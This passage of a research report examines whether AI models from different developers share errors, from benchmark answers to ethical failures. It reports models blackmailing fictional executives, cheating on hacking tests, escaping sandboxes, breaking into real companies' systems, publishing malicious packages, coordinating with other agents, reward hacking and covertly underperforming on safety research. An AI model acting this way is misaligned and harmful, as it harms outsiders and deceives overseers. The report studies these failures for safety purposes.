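Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of cost, and several of the models they used were already old. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash make simple mistakes that newer models don't, so 0.44 may not apply to current models. Ron and colleagues used more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had fewer failures to study and found them more concentrated, but one problem is too few to establish a trend.

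Newer models may fail too rarely on small tasks for anyone to measure how their failures coincide. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services five times each, and all 15 programs passed every test. The study therefore used 46 versions of the services with deliberately planted faults. The tests Claude had written while building the services caught 85% of these faults on average. Tests it wrote in a fresh conversation, first from the specification alone and then with the finished program as well, caught 95%. Tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote in the same way caught 85%.

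Sion and April preregistered a test of whether changing provider would make a difference. It did, but in the wrong direction. Claude caught 13 of the planted faults more easily, GPT-5.5 caught none more easily, and the other 33 showed no difference. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester. The tests also measured how well a model finds faults that someone else planted, not whether two models would make the same mistakes themselves.

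## How similar are different developers' models in their other mistakes?

Models from different developers also share mistakes outside programming, on exam questions, forecasts and numerical estimates. The overlap is usually greater among more accurate models. Models from different developers share fewer mistakes than models from the same developer, but the difference is small in most of the studies.

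### Why raw agreement is misleading

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and count as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 90 and their errors are independent, both are right on about 81 (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and both are wrong on about 1, so they agree on about 82. The table compares this pair with three others.

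| Each model is right on | Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agree on | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | independent | 81 | 18 | 1 | 82 | 0 |
| 90 | overlapping | 85 | 10 | 5 | 90 | 0.44 |
| 50 | independent | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | overlapping | 36 | 28 | 36 | 72 | 0.44 |

The accurate models with independent errors agree on 82 questions, while the poor models with overlapping errors agree on only 72. The last column corrects for the effect of accuracy by dividing the agreement above what independent errors would produce by the maximum possible excess. For the second row, that is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.44.

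The two overlapping pairs have the same corrected similarity but different dependency factors. The accurate pair is wrong together five times as often as it would be if the models' errors were independent, and the less accurate pair 1.4 times as often. Numbers from studies that use different measures are therefore hard to compare.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine this correction in two ways. They count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and they use the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. Two models that split 49–51 and 51–49 between two options then count as nearly identical, although their top choices differ. The resulting measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as their mistakes become more alike.

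*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure. Among the questions that two models both got wrong, it counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. This excludes agreement on right answers, but unlike the dependency factor, it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used two public collections of AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the AI company Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The other, Stanford's Helm, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each.

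When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to separate the effects of features that two models share. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points. For two models of average accuracy, using different developers therefore removes roughly a fifth of the agreement above chance on Hugging Face and less than a tenth on Helm.

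When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they chose the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points more often on Helm and 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

The third dataset was closer to practical use. Twenty models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and the researchers rated a quarter of the combinations by hand. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd one makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

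The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used the same model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interviews. If each firm instead picked applicants independently at random, almost everyone would get at least one. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. Mixing models therefore helped a great deal here, despite the correlation. Some of the remaining 20% may also have been unsuitable for the job.

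### When one model judges another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' answers to exam questions without showing them the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The judges still favored similar models after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, even when those models came from other companies.

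Kim and colleagues found the same problem with a simpler method, in which the judge marks an answer right if it matches the judge's own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were different.

The two studies also agree that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model only with other developers' models in its group. But both teams took many of their models and questions from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so their findings are not fully independent.

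### Are errors still converging?

The 2025 studies covered models of the Llama 3 and GPT-4o generation. More recent results generally show that strong models still share errors, but most compare different models at a single point in time, so they can't establish a trend.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares AI models as judges that choose the better of two responses. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The average across all six leading models was 0.44, so a panel of the six carries about as much information as 1.9 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of open-weight models (which anyone can download) was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate.

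In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But forecasting errors can be correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. If two forecasters both sensibly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both have a large error in the same direction.

Some results don't fit the pattern. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The scores of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the weaker models averaged 0.90. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) comes closer to testing change over time. It used models from OpenAI and Google to measure features of texts, such as sentiment, then replaced them with newer ones. The newer models agreed more, but on one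 measure this was partly because they followed the counting rule more correctly, which doesn't show that their remaining mistakes are becoming more similar.

Even when mixing developers does lower the correlation, the benefit may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models are both wrong as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

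where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on claims that were true or false, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly.

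For example, if two models are each wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases where both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with one that is wrong 5% of the time reduces it to 2.9%. Adding a more accurate model from the same family can therefore prevent more joint errors than adding a less similar model from a different family.

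There may also be a more precise way to choose diverse models than by company name. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers to open-ended questions when it processed them together. They then subtracted what the answers' length and mix of characters would predict. Pairs that still looked similar after this correction tended to share more wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the uncorrected measure showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction. Groups of five models chosen for diversity on the corrected measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain was modest partly because their 38 models, from 20 providers, differed so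 little.

### Are the questions simply hard?

The corrections for accuracy described above treat all questions as equally hard. If some are harder for all models, models will tend to get the same questions wrong even if they have nothing else in common, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so choosing the same one is weaker evidence of similarity than a comparison with random choice suggests. Kim and colleagues acknowledged both problems.

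Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two collections of answers. They assigned each model an ability and each answer option a difficulty. Once they accounted for both, most of the correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The models may still not be independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no unexplained correlation, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models for comparison. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any correlation. In the Hugging Face data, the models still fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them and how, rather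 than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real similarity that difficulty doesn't explain.

Goel and colleagues found that models were about equally similar on easy and hard questions, and only slightly more similar on the hardest. This suggests that difficulty doesn't explain why more accurate models are more similar, but it could still account for much of the similarity itself.

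Whether another developer's model would avoid a joint error depends on what caused it. A question that is hard because it requires a long calculation won't get easier with a different developer's model. But if models get a question wrong only because every developer trained on the same mistaken source, a model trained on something else might get it right.

A wrong answer key can also make good models seem to fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checks for this in rough numerical estimates. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so the answer key was not the main cause of the shared errors.

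### Shared text and similar methods

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. This is probably an important cause of shared errors, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models' answers about 300 writing systems deviated from the correct pattern in similar ways. The paper attributes this to shared training text. That explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require training similar models on different text and comparing their errors.

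Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, provide some evidence that later training doesn't easily remove what a model learns from this text. They trained a Llama model that had been through only this first stage (a base model) on about a thousand examples of following instructions, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It needed five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to learn it. The experiment was about clichés within one model, not mistakes shared between several, but it suggests that developers who start from similar text may have to work deliberately to make their models different.

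Later training may also make models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that as accuracy rose, similarity increased faster among models trained to follow instructions than among base models, perhaps because developers used similar instruction data. They also compared two Falcon models, from the Technology Innovation Institute, with models from Meta and Mistral. One Falcon model used the transformer architecture, like the Meta and Mistral models, and the other used an alternative called Mamba.

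| CAPA similarity | Base models | Instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer, different architecture | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Different developer, same architecture | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Different developer, different architecture | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and methods. The base models fit that conclusion, since the two Falcon models were the most alike. But among the instruction-trained models, the Falcon transformer was more similar to other developers' transformers than to the Falcon Mamba model. The comparison includes only one base and one instruction-trained Mamba model, so it can't settle the question, but it suggests that a new developer using the same methods may add less diversity than a new method.

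Developers also compete on the same benchmarks, so they may all fix the weaknesses those benchmarks reveal and neglect the others. None of these studies tests that explanation.

### Learning from other models' outputs

Models from different companies may not have been developed separately. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but such a close match is hard to explain without a common origin.

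Developers can also train one model on text written by another, a form of distillation, and wrong answers in that text can pass directly to the new model. Some traits can even pass through data that seems unrelated to them, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal.

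Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to have the same base model. Later experiments show that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't essential, so changing developer may not fully prevent it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on them, another copy of that model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on them did so in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

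*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the teacher and student models had in common, using small models whose training is public. Preferences could pass between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in a control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

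It is unclear how much this effect matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. It also usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. They consider it too fragile to pass on traits reliably. But Tang and colleagues produced it while training all of a small model's weights, so it doesn't always depend on LoRA.

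These experiments mostly used numbers and favourite animals, and didn't measure whether the models then made the same mistakes. Preferences are more likely to pass between real developers' models through ordinary text. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which this happened between model families, even after researchers had filtered the text. Using models from different developers therefore removes this cause of similarity only if neither developer trained on the other's outputs and they didn't both train on a third developer's outputs.

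## Do models from different developers share ethical failures?

Models from different developers share some ethical failures. In tests, models from several companies have blackmailed fictional executives, broken explicit rules to finish a task, and hacked into the computers of real companies unrelated to the test. But most published results give only each model's own failure rate, not how often several developers' models fail in the same case, which is what Knight and Leveson measured for programs. Models also differ widely, even when they come from the same developer.

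### What counts as a failure

Knight and Leveson could check every output against a reference program, but ethics has none, so researchers first have to decide what counts as a failure. The easiest failures to identify are breaches of a written rule or of a norm that nearly everybody accepts. If a test's instructions forbid attacking a certain computer and a model attacks it, the test record is enough to show that the model broke the rule.

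Contested dilemmas are harder to score. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used AI models to write hundreds of thousands of requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. One was about charging different prices in regions with different incomes, and one response stressed fairness while another stressed the market. Since both values are reasonable, ten developers' models all stressing fairness would not count as ten errors, and an even split would not mean that half of them had avoided a mistake.

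Even judging models against a written rule can give odd results. All the OpenAI models in the study refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, because the spec requires them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. By that standard the models shared a failure, although many people would say they were right to refuse.

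Zhang and colleagues had three models from different companies judge 5,000 responses against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% of them, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each objected to about 36%. Any two judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses, compared with just over half if they had objected at random at those rates. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, but Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate.

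The way researchers combine the judges' verdicts can greatly change the number of joint failures they count. In the scenarios where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, all five broke the Model Spec 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to object to each response, and 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough. A judge that misreads a rule will mark down every model that gives the same answer, so bad judging can create apparent joint failures, just as a wrong answer key can.

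### How to measure joint failures

A good study would use several thousand cases, most of them ordinary and some difficult. Researchers would decide in advance which norm applies to each case, then give every case to models from many developers. People who didn't know which model had written a response would judge whether it broke the norm. The researchers would then count how often two or more models failed on the same case and compare that with the rate expected if the models failed independently.

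AI models have one advantage over finished programs here because their responses vary. Researchers can give a model the same case a hundred times and directly estimate its chance of failing, without needing many separately written versions. With such estimates for two models, they could use Littlewood and Miller's formula to calculate how often both would fail, and from that the dependency factor.

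Zhang and colleagues come closest to this, but only for models from one developer. In a random sample of 1,000 of their scenarios, at least one of the five OpenAI models failed to comply clearly with the Model Spec in 23.9%, and all five failed in 1.1%. They don't give each model's own failure rate, but these figures limit what it can be. The average would be highest if exactly four models had failed in every scenario where some but not all of them did. It would then be

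(5 × 1.1% + 4 × 22.8%) / 5 ≈ 19%.

If five models each failed independently in 19% of scenarios, all five would fail together in about 0.03%. The observed rate is at least 40 times that, and the real factor is probably much higher, because four models are unlikely to have failed every time.

Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these joint failures to the Model Spec. Under the spec, for example, models should assume that users have good intentions but also withhold dangerous information. When a researcher asks a risky question, a model may break the first rule by refusing or the second by answering. A faulty specification can cause joint failures in N-version programming in the same way.

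Disagreement between models doesn't protect against joint failure, because they can break the rules in different ways. In a sample drawn from all the scenarios where the five models' responses differed widely, all five failed 5.1% of the time, nearly five times as often as in the random sample.

The study measures differences in values between developers' models, not joint failures. It compares twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, scoring each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of two competing values. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of 300,000 scenarios. This high count is less surprising given that twelve models make 66 pairs and the researchers designed the scenarios to divide them. Still, the models differed consistently by company. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasised emotional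 depth, and the models from OpenAI and xAI favoured efficiency.

The researchers also looked for responses that differed sharply from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Every developer's models gave some that were clearly bad, so each company's models have failings that most of the others lack. But this search can't detect a failure common to all twelve models, because none of them would stand out, just as comparing the outputs of several programs can't reveal a mistake they all make.

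### Breaking the rules of a test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured a simpler ethical failure, cheating on tests. It tests models' hacking skills with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into simulated computers and find a hidden string of characters, the flag. Each exercise has rules about what the model may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test.

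According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI used an automated monitor that may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher.

Models from both developers therefore cheat, but the averages don't show whether they cheat on the same exercises. If GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview cheated independently, both would cheat in about 1% of cases (12.6% × 7.8%). But their individual rates would be the same if they never cheated in the same case, or if Sol cheated in every case where Mythos Preview did, so the dependency factor could be anything from 0 to about 8. AISI has the records to narrow this down, but has published only a rate for each model.

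AISI found that different models favoured different kinds of cheating. That might make their failures easier to tell apart, but the failures would still coincide. If one model looks up the answer and another attacks the test software, both have broken the rules of the same exercise.

In 2025, Anthropic tested how 16 leading models from several developers behaved as employees' assistants in fictional companies. It designed some scenarios so that a model could achieve its goal only by doing harm. The models lied, blackmailed people and stole company secrets. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for the leading models in one scenario. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that such consistency across providers "suggests this is not a quirk of any particular company's approach".

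That is a reasonable conclusion, but these figures don't measure correlation either. At these rates, two models that behaved independently would both choose blackmail in at least 42% of paired runs (65% × 65%). In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the scenario is a single, very hard input, and the blackmail rates are estimates of its difficulty for different models.

Correlation appears when such a scenario is one of many. Anthropic found that the models preferred ethical methods when they had any, and it knew of no case like this in real use. Suppose that two developers' models have no ethical way to reach their goals in the same 1 in 10,000 tasks, and that each misbehaves in 80% of those tasks and behaves well in all the others. Their dependency factor would be 10,000, because every failure of either model would occur in the same rare kind of task. Models can therefore behave well nearly all the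 time and still have highly correlated failures.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real companies' computers during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July and later found a fourth. OpenAI and Meta made similar disclosures in August. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

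All these tests involved the same outside testing company, Irregular, which complicates what looks like strong evidence of a shared failing. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all been using Irregular, and Willison (2026) notes that Google's incidents also happened in one of its tests.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the incidents to a single exercise, in which a model had to help a malicious employee of a made-up company get into its database. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name, but it matched a real website. The test machines were also connected to the internet, although OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic had both told their models that they weren't. In a small number of runs, models targeted the real website instead of the simulated one. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also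 hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta also blamed the test set-up for its model's break-in. Google's case may extend beyond this exercise, since it involved three companies, which can't all have owned the matching website.

Irregular therefore doubts that the incident reveals anything notable about any particular model. The website had weak security, and most leading models could have broken into it. Irregular has an interest in saying this, since if the models all behaved normally, only the test needs fixing. Developers, though, have an interest in blaming the tester.

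Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports a separate incident in which an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, rather than through an open connection. The agent then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's public AI models.

### Was it the models or the tests?

The shared test setup was clearly one cause. If Irregular's machines had been offline, no model could have reached the real website. The false statement that there was no internet access also gave every model the same reason to treat real computers as part of the game.

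But the set-up didn't force any model to attack. Anthropic investigated this by rerunning its models from particular moments in the incident records, sometimes with the evidence changed. In reruns that began just after Claude Opus 4.7 had found the real company, it took some action against the company's systems 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice to the website saying that access was not permitted, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading. It fell to zero when they put a firmer prohibition in the instructions.

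This helps to explain why the break-ins were so rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but that figure includes all the simulations in which a model never came across a real target. Opus 4.7 seldom had the opportunity to attack a real company by mistake, but when it had one, it usually attacked. A real target was therefore another rare but very hard input.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Anthropic wrote that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated. In September, after learning more, it withdrew much of that defence. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

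Anthropic thus reached two different verdicts from the same records within two months, which shows how hard it is to score ethical failures. This reversal is also a reason for caution about the other developers' incidents. OpenAI says that its model mistook the real website for part of the simulation, but Anthropic originally said the same about Claude and changed its mind only after a much closer investigation.

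### One failure with several causes

Even among Claude models, the break-ins had different immediate causes. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was dealing with a real company, and said so 89% of the time when the researchers interrupted it to ask. But it usually assumed the company had agreed to take part, and it almost never checked.

Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software, and 15 real computers ran it. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong if the internet were real, but then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026. Adding further signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

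An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it was using was real, wrongly concluded that the whole thing was a replica, and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns from that point it continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete. It tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it eventually broke into somebody else's machine.

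In N-version terms, these are coincident failures, because different models did the same kind of wrong thing in similar situations. Whether they are also common-mode failures depends on how broadly you define the cause. Anthropic attributes them to the same two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. But Opus 4.7 usually stopped at a clear "keep out" notice, while Mythos 5 usually didn't stop when it got more evidence that the target was real, so fixing one model's mistake would not necessarily have fixed the other's.

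### Same test, different conduct

A similar incident at AISI in July 2026 allows a direct comparison between models, because seven of them took the same kind of test. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

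| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused to accept the code. AISI found that a faulty prompt had made the exercise look impossible in some runs, which may have encouraged such behaviour. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

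These figures suggest that models can behave very differently under the same conditions, but they don't show how large the difference is, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left messages on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, inviting other agents to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

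Eckhardt and Lee's theory doesn't cover this kind of dependence, in which one model's misconduct gives another the means to misbehave. The separately written programs in the 1980s experiments couldn't affect each other this way, but AI agents that share the internet can.

Anthropic later built simulations of the incidents and ran eight of its models through them. In one simulation, models could find the flag only by going outside the permitted limits. Anthropic counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another simulation, models had ordinary technical jobs that they couldn't finish without trying to escape their *sandbox*, the sealed environment they worked in.

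| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Another AI model ran the simulation and tried to provoke misconduct, so the exact percentages depend on how it did this. The models also did severe harm only after correctly saying that something about the situation was fake. Still, all eight faced similar provocation, and their rates ranged from 12% to 82% in one test and from 0% to 70% in the other. A model's developer is a poor guide to how often the model will fail.

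The models also failed in different places. When Anthropic restarted its models from the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, Opus 5 never went ahead. When it restarted them from the point just before the research model began attacking its neighbours on the network, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. These tests cover only the model's next step, so they are weak evidence of how a whole run would end. But they are the closest this research comes to Littlewood and Miller's favourable case, in which the inputs that are hard for one version are easy for another.

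### Failings that come and go between models

There is some evidence of this across developers too. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the events that led OpenAI's agent to break into Hugging Face. None of its eight released models carried out the attack in any run, and lack of skill doesn't explain this, because the simulation was easier than the real break-in. But several of the same models broke other rules in the other two simulations often enough that it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic's models are free of the general problem.

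OpenAI's next model also seems to lack this particular failing. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

But Astra had a new failing. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when similar tasks were presented as research to make models more capable. Astra did not admit to doing worse. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap. Someone who switched from Sol to Astra would therefore have exchanged one ethical failing for another while staying with the same developer.

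These cases are evidence against the idea that all advanced models converge on the same vices. They also make it hard to say which failings two developers' models share at any given time, since a new release can add or remove one within months.

### Similar training pressure

Developers who reward similar behaviour can give their models similar failings, even if they share no data. Much of a model's later training uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has a loophole, training also rewards the model for using it, a behaviour researchers call *reward hacking*.

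Anthropic found mild examples in its own training records. In one, a model recognised that its instructions forbade force-closing a program, but did it anyway because the grader would look only at the final file. An automatic search flagged about 2% to 4% of training attempts for similar reasoning. In the largest group, the model's excuse was that the tests wouldn't check.

Experimental evidence suggests that such habits can spread to more serious misconduct. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit loopholes. This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason its models differ so much in how often they try to leave their sandboxes.

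Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to study the related tendency of models to do what they believe their grader wants. Apollo Research, where several of them work, reports that the grader's supposed preferences shifted the model's behaviour by 33% on average, and by 86% after training that encouraged reward hacking. Both this model and Opus 4.8 had received training intended to produce the habit, so the experiments show that training can cause it, but not how much of it ordinary training causes.

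In theory, the pressure may grow as training becomes more varied. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to compare two ways of earning a high score. An AI model can learn a separate habit for each kind of task, or it can learn to work out what the grader will reward. A task-specific habit is reinforced only when its task comes up, while thinking about the grader can be reinforced in all of them. With enough different tasks, the general strategy can become dominant even if the model hardly ever used it at first. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) likewise predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere.

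If this is right, developers that train on ever wider collections of tasks will push their models towards the same strategy, even if the models started from different text. The models would then be most likely to fail together when breaking a rule would earn a high score and nobody seems to be checking. That fits the cheating, the sandbox escapes and the break-ins, which all happened while models were trying to complete an assigned task. It wouldn't explain other failings, such as Astra's poor work on safety research.

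There is weaker evidence that this pressure explains the 2026 incidents. Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the mild form did not become more common as training went on. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and concluded that the details of each model's training matter a great deal. Biased reasoning became less common, for example, when Anthropic added more training exercises designed to teach good conduct, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of the eleven models it compared.

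## What would mixing AI models protect against?

Mixing AI models from different developers would mainly protect people from failings that only some of the models have, and much less from failings they share. The benefit also depends on how people combine the models. Several models could vote on each decision, any one of them could block it, or different models could serve different people.

Suppose clients sometimes ask AI accountants to do something improper, such as backdating an invoice, and each model wrongly agrees 1 time in 100. Researchers haven't published how often different developers' models fail ethically in the same cases, so the calculations below use invented figures. They assume that either a tenth or half of each model's failures come from causes that make every model fail, and that the rest are independent. The correlation between any two models' failures is then about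 0.1 or 0.5.

### Voting on each decision

If three models each fail in about 10 cases per 1,000, and half of each model's failures are common to all three, a majority vote fails in 5 cases per 1,000 because of the common failures. The remaining failures are independent, and two of them coincide in fewer than 0.1 cases per 1,000 (3 × 0.005²). The vote therefore fails in about 5.1 cases per 1,000, half as often as a single model. If only a tenth of the failures are common, it fails in about 1.2 cases per 1,000. Adding more models would hardly help in either case, because the common failures would remain.

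The result of a three-way vote also depends on how often all three models are right together, as Zhang points out in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), so the correlation between pairs isn't enough to predict it. Suppose that each model shares half its failures with one of the others and half with the third, but all three never fail at once. The correlation between any two is still about 0.5, but every failure now defeats the vote because two models share it. Each of the three pairs fails together 5 times in 1,000, so the vote fails 15 times in 1,000, compared with 10 for a single model.

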